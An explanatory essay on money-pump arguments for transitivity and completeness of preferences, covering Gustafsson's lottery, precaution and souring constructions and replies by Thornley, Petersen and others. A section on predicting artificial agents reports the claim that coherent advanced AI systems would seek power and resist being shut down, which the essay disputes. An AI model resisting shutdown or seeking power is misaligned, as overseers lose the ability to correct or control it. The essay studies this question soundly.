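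This stronger principle, eventwise dominance, is close to the independence axiom of expected utility theory, on which mixing the same third prospect into two options shouldn't change which one an agent prefers. If two gambles give the same prize on tails and different lotteries on heads, eventwise dominance requires the agent to prefer the gamble whose lottery she prefers. Gustafsson concedes that the principle may seem to assume part of what he has to prove in his later argument for independence, and that the small-bonus approach is better in this respect. He says this about the principle in general, and his book doesn't discuss Mongin's note. He doesn't need eventwise dominance for the climber in Mongin's original example, since plain dominance is enough there.

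Mongin's objection still holds for an agent who cares about the chance device, whatever device the exploiter picks. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of everything the agent cares about, so "three lumps on red" and "three lumps on blue" would be different outcomes for this agent. The exploiter couldn't move a prize from one column of the table to another, because "three lumps on red" can't happen on blue. Gustafsson's arguments assume that the situations they describe are possible, which he admits is a substantial assumption. So the lottery argument may not apply to everyone with intransitive preferences, though nothing about ordinary coffee drinkers suggests that they are exceptions.

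### Sticking to a plan

Fishburn complains that money pumps bring in strategy and deception, which go beyond the basic problem of choice. He finds it hard to imagine a sensible person taking part once they understand the scheme, even if their preferences are cyclic. The Upfront Money Pump involves no deception, since the drinker knows about all three offers in advance. But she might still decide at the start to refuse them all and then stick to that decision, which philosophers call resolute choice. She would then keep L1 without paying anything.

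Gustafsson replies that resolute choice stops looking plausible once someone spells out how it works. Suppose the drinker has refused twice and can now swap L1 for L3, which she prefers. If she refuses while still preferring L3, she acts against her own all-things-considered preference. She adopted the plan because it was better than paying to keep L1, but paying is no longer an option, and her only alternative to keeping L1 is now L3.

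Adopting the plan may have changed her preferences so that she now prefers L1. If so, she has avoided the pump by giving up the cycle, which Gustafsson counts as a success for the argument. Or the plan may have left her unable to accept. In that case, she had an extra option at the start, to bind herself, which the original problem didn't include. Even if it did, binding herself might not be worthwhile.

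A milder policy is to follow a plan unless she prefers to depart from it. This resembles the policy of keeping the cup she has whenever she is indifferent, which protected her from the non-forcing pump. It does not help here, because the lotteries have replaced her indifference with a strict preference for L3.

In the most promising version, she cares about the plan itself. Other things being equal, she prefers L3 to L1, but she prefers L1 with her resolution kept to L3 with it broken. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, because her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply and having made a decision isn't a further reason to stick to it. He says much the same about a bare wish not to be pumped. After the first offer she can no longer be pumped, so the wish gives her no reason to refuse L2 or L3. She can foresee this from the start, and should treat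 the free L1 as already lost.

He acknowledges that this goes beyond purely formal decision theory, which places no limits on what a rational agent may care about. Many people do value keeping their resolutions, and someone who sees nothing irrational in that will not accept his answer. But the agent's desire to keep her resolution would have to outweigh her preference for L3, and most people don't care that much about sticking to a plan to turn down coffee vouchers.

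### Offering all the tickets at once

In "The Irrelevance of the Diachronic Money-Pump Argument for Acyclicity" (2013), Gustafsson tries to avoid the question of plans. He argues that if the argument from successive trades is sound, so is a version in which the agent faces all the options at once. Suppose the owner offers L1, L2 and L3 together and the drinker must take one. She has no later offers to foresee or resist, but she will prefer another ticket to whichever she takes. Davidson and his co-authors made the same complaint about strict cycles.

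Levy, in "Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic" (2014), replies that the standard objections to the trading version have counterparts for the lottery version, so it is no improvement. Adrian Piper, in "The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic" (2014), objects that Gustafsson relies on a false analogy. Transitive pairwise preferences yield a ranking of three options, but intransitive ones don't, so on her view the drinker's preferences between pairs of tickets don't supply a ranking of all three.

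Fishburn's book suggests that the drinker could instead let chance pick her ticket. In his theory, if an agent has a strict preference cycle over three options, some random mixture of them is always at least as preferred as each option. With a fair die and the roll-by-roll version of φ, an equal draw among the three tickets is such a mixture. She would prefer no ticket to the draw beforehand, but she would still prefer another ticket to the one she drew.

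Gustafsson's 2022 book also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on the simultaneous version. If there are infinitely many options, each less preferred than some other, even an agent with faultless preferences has to pass up something better. That problem doesn't arise with three tickets, but it shows that passing up something better isn't always a sign of irrationality. In the book he rests his case on exploitation instead, which brings back the sequence of offers and the dispute about plans.

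## The argument's place in the case for expected utility theory

Money pumps are a type of argument that writers on artificial intelligence call coherence arguments. These aim to show that an agent who violates some requirement will, in some situation, follow a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. In his 2022 book, Gustafsson looks for such arguments for four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), which together entail expected utility theory for prospects with finitely many outcomes.

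Gustafsson begins with acyclicity, which forbids cycles of strict preference. It isn't one of the four axioms, but the case for transitivity relies on it. He then turns to completeness, transitivity and independence, in that order. Someone violates independence if she prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into each option. The last axiom is continuity. If X is strictly preferred to Y and Y to Z, continuity requires that some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. Gustafsson finds only an argument for it that is "almost a money-pump argument".

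The order matters because the arguments for the last three axioms all assume completeness, and the argument for independence also assumes transitivity. If the coffee drinker's preferences were rational, the argument for independence would also lose a premise.

### Preferences with gaps

The 2010 paper dealt only with complete preferences. An agent with preferential gaps can violate transitivity in further ways, because she can fail to rank a at least as high as c without preferring c to a. There are three patterns:

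- a P b, b P c, a # c
- a P b, b I c, a # c
- a I b, b I c, a # c

(The second has a mirror image, with a I b and b P c.) The three lotteries don't turn any of these into a cycle. For any two of the lotteries, there is a state in which one gives a and the other gives c, and a lottery dominates the other only if its prize in that state is at least as preferred. If there is a gap between a and c, neither prize is at least as preferred as the other, so neither lottery dominates.

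Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, similarly argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences can be incomplete, but works if they must be complete, even if they can be indeterminate. His example is someone comparing a career as a clarinettist with a career in law, who doesn't want to judge either to be at least as preferred as the other. She may have a preferential gap, which would make her preferences incomplete. Or her preferences may be complete but indeterminate, so that she prefers one career or is indifferent, with no definite fact about which. A natural explanation for the difference is that every way of settling an indeterminate preference gives complete preferences, to which the pump applies. So a full defence of transitivity needs a separate argument against preferential gaps.

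### The pump against gaps

Unlike indifference, a gap can persist when either option gets slightly better or worse. Suppose a traveller has a gap between a free trip to Florida and one to California, and adding or subtracting a dollar or two doesn't close it. In this version of Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, she holds the Florida trip, and an exploiter will make up to four offers, stopping if she accepts one. She knows all the offers in advance.

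| Offer | What she gets if she accepts |
|---|---|
| First | Florida, minus $1 |
| Second | Florida, minus $2 |
| Third | California |
| Fourth | California, minus $1 |
| None accepted | Florida |

She could accept or refuse the fourth offer. At the third, accepting gets her California for free. Refusing gets her either California minus $1 or Florida, which she doesn't prefer to California, so Gustafsson concludes that she must accept. The second offer is then a choice between Florida minus $2 and California, and again she could choose either. At the first offer, accepting gets her Florida minus $1. Refusing gets her either Florida minus $2 or California, which she doesn't prefer to Florida minus $1. So she must pay the dollar, although she could have kept Florida for free by refusing every offer.

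The pump depends on the rule she follows at the first and third offers. She must take X now if waiting would leave her only a choice between a slightly worse version of X and something she doesn't prefer to X. Gustafsson defends this precaution principle by supposing that she turns down free California and then pays a dollar for it. Together, those two choices are irrational. If nothing is wrong with her beliefs or preferences, at least one of the choices must be irrational by itself. It can't be the second, because free California is no longer available and she doesn't prefer Florida, so it must be the first. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she does later, so turning down free California would be irrational even if she went on to choose Florida.

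That conclusion is hard to accept if she is certain that she would choose Florida, since waiting then seems harmless. Gustafsson replies that none of his premises concerns what she expects to do, so they are no less plausible when she is certain. To resist the conclusion, she could say that paying for California would be irrational *because* she had already refused it for free. But this violates his premise of Decision-Tree Separability, on which only the options still open to her matter.

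He also assumes that if a gap survives a small loss on one side, it survives some small loss on the other. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best pumps against strict cycles. Many decision theorists don't require completeness. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), they require only that preferences be coherently extendible, which roughly means that the gaps can be filled in to give preferences that satisfy the axioms.

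### Two routes to transitivity

If rational preferences are complete and acyclic, only PPI- and PII-preferences remain to be ruled out. Gustafsson does this in two ways in his book. One is the 2010 construction, with eventwise dominance in place of the original principle. The other is the souring approach, which revives the idea behind small bonuses. It assumes that if an agent is indifferent between x and y, she prefers x to any souring of y that she considers worse than y.

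The coffee drinker prefers three lumps for two cents to one lump for free. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so she prefers one lump for free to two lumps for a cent, and two lumps for a cent to three lumps for two cents. The charges turn her preferences into a strict cycle, so the exploiter can use the Upfront Money Pump. With PPI-preferences, he has to sour only one option, because there is only one tie to break.

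The traveller who is *indifferent* between the two trips, and stays indifferent when one costs a dollar, is still a counter-example to the premise about sourings. But because her indifference survives small losses, it behaves like a gap, and Gustafsson can now answer that the Precaution Money Pump works on her as well. The reasoning about the four offers is the same whether she has a gap or is indifferent.

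So either a small loss breaks her ties, which gives her a strict cycle, or it doesn't, and she pays a dollar to keep Florida. This avoids the regress of ever smaller bonuses, but the souring approach now depends on the precaution principle. The lottery construction is better for anyone who finds that principle too strong, because it doesn't depend on it.

Gustafsson gives a separate money pump for the weaker requirement that *strict* preference be transitive, which PPI-preferences violate. In this example, Mr. S. prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and the associate one to the assistant one, but is indifferent between the full and assistant posts. He holds the full professorship, and the department head makes him up to four offers.

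| Offer | What he gets if he accepts |
|---|---|
| First | Full professorship, minus $25 |
| Second | Associate professorship |
| Third | Assistant professorship, plus $25 |
| Fourth | Assistant professorship |
| None accepted | Full professorship |

He could accept or reject the fourth offer. Accepting the third offer is better than one of those results and at least as good as the other, so by precaution he would accept it. He would rather have the associate professorship than the result of accepting the third offer, so he would accept the second. He would rather pay $25 for the full professorship than have the associate professorship, so he accepts the first. The sums only need to be small enough not to reverse his strict preferences.

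This pump requires only that an extra $25 doesn't make the assistant professorship worse than the full professorship, not that a small payment breaks a tie. Even the indifferent traveller could accept the equivalent claim about her trips.

The money pump doesn't work on PII-preferences, because the agent is then indifferent between b and c. If the exploiter improves c, the agent may prefer it to b, and she would then refuse the second offer and wait for the third. PII-preferences also satisfy the weaker requirement. The coffee drinker has only one strict preference among her three cups, so she never has two in a row. Gustafsson has to use sourings or lotteries to exploit her.

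### Circles among incomplete preferences

The coffee drinker can't escape by rejecting completeness, because her three preferences have no gaps. Gustafsson generalizes this point with a requirement he calls Strong Acyclicity. If X1 is at least as preferred as X2, X2 as X3, and so on up to Xn, then Xn must not be strictly preferred to X1. This rules out any circle of weak preferences that contains a strict one, including strict cycles, PPI-preferences and PII-preferences. It doesn't rule out the three patterns with a gap, because the gap leaves the circle open.

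The lottery argument works for a circle of any length, including the thousand cups. In every state, neighbouring lotteries give neighbouring options from the circle, so dominance applies to each pair and the lotteries form a strict cycle. The exploiter offers L1 with a charge, followed by L2, L3 and the rest. Working backwards, the agent compares each lottery only with the next one in the circle. She will still pay even if she has gaps everywhere else, including between options on opposite sides of the circle.

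The souring approach gets the same result by replacing the indifferences in the circle with strict preferences, one at a time. Neither argument assumes completeness. Gustafsson needs completeness for full transitivity only to rule out the three patterns with a preferential gap.

Strong Acyclicity also fits the view that preferences need only be coherently extendible. Someone with one of the gap patterns could fill the gap so that her preferences become transitive. The coffee drinker has no gap to fill, so her preferences fail even this more permissive requirement.

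### Predicting what artificial agents will do

Some writers on AI safety use coherence arguments to predict how AI systems will behave. They reason that sufficiently advanced systems won't follow dominated strategies, and that "coherence theorems" show that any agent who reliably avoids such strategies can be represented as maximizing expected utility. They often add that such agents are likely to seek power and resist being shut down.

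Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) argues that no theorem shows that agents who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, states that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, and it doesn't mention dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments do involve dominated strategies, but they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false.

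Thornley focuses on completeness. An agent with preferential gaps could adopt a policy of never choosing anything it strictly disprefers to an option it has already turned down. The traveller who refused to pay one dollar for Florida would then refuse to pay two. If the agent foresees the offers and its strict preferences are transitive, this policy never makes it act against a strict preference. Gustafsson might deny that rationality *requires* anyone to take past offers into account. But an AI system could be built to do so, which is enough to undermine the prediction.

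The policy helps the coffee drinker less. Suppose she has refused to pay for L1 and has then refused L2. She now wants to swap L1 for L3, but she prefers L2 to L3, so the policy forbids the swap and she has to act against a strict preference. Thornley says that if completeness is false, money pumps haven't established transitivity either. That is true of the full transitivity axiom, but it doesn't undermine the argument for Strong Acyclicity.

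One reader of the post suggested using a small bonus to pump an agent with PPI-preferences. Thornley replied that this doesn't cover the case where a P b, b P c, and a # c. Another reader proposed letting such an agent choose between a and c, and then, if it chose c, selling it b for a penny and a for another penny. An agent that foresees this will take a at the start, even if a costs a penny, since choosing c would lead to paying two. Without the later offers it might have chosen c, so it is paying to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that the agent never ends up with something it likes strictly less than another available option.

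*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell 2023) argues that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to fill them in. Suppose two friends share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy above both and the other ranks it below both, so the pair has a gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings. They can agree in advance to give up some vetoes at random, so that they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the friends look ahead when they make this agreement but not when they trade. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) replies with theorems showing that gaps don't force an agent into dominated strategies.

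### Treating gaps as ties

Readers of *Why Not Subagents?* also argued about a version of dominance that treats gaps as ties, so that an agent must prefer one lottery to another if its prize is better in some state and not worse in any. Gustafsson's lotteries would then also work against the two gap patterns that contain a strict preference. But Thornley pointed out that this principle produces cycles from preferences that seem reasonable. Suppose the traveller has a gap between Florida and California, and a coin toss decides each ticket's prize.

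| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket | California | California |
| Second ticket | California, minus $1 | Florida, plus $1 |
| Third ticket | Florida | Florida |
| Fourth ticket | Florida, minus $1 | California, plus $1 |

Each ticket has a better prize than the next on one side of the coin, and there is a preferential gap between their prizes on the other side. The fourth ticket compares with the first in the same way. A single coin toss is enough for all four comparisons, contrary to one commenter's objection that the states change from one comparison to the next.

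Francis and Gustafsson do the same with three gambles. In the traveller's case, the gambles rotate Florida plus a dollar, California and plain Florida across three equally likely states. Gustafsson used the same construction in 2010, with ties instead of gaps, but there he kept his dominance principle and rejected the preferences. He and Francis now conclude that the principle is false if such gaps are rational.

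They treat gaps differently from ties because someone with a gap between being a lawyer and being a poet has a financial reason to favour one and a reason of fulfilment to favour the other. A state in which she gets one career instead of the other therefore isn't neutral, even though she prefers neither overall. The coffee drinker cares only about taste and can't taste the difference between two lumps of sugar and three, so her ties are neutral.

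The traveller who says she is indifferent is a harder case. Florida and California each have attractions that the other lacks, so she could use this reasoning to reject the 2010 dominance principle too. Gustafsson would then have to rely on the Precaution Money Pump against her.

Francis and Gustafsson also reject Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent may prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that this principle conflicts with independence if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. Francis and Gustafsson give the example of choosing between a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation and an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The first job offers more money and more vacation than the gamble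 does on average, so someone might well prefer it to the gamble without preferring it to either of the gamble's outcomes.

Francis and Gustafsson defend stochastic dominance, the principle that an agent must prefer a gamble that gives her better chances of getting outcomes she prefers. Suppose one gamble gives the traveller Florida on heads and California on tails, and another gives her California plus a dollar on heads and Florida plus a dollar on tails. If she has a preferential gap between the trips, she doesn't prefer the second gamble's prize whichever way the coin lands. But they say she must prefer the second gamble, because it gives her the same chances of the same trips with an extra dollar.

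They support this with the idea that it shouldn't matter which prize goes with which side of the coin. For someone with the coffee drinker's preferences, this idea conflicts with dominance when the die is fair.
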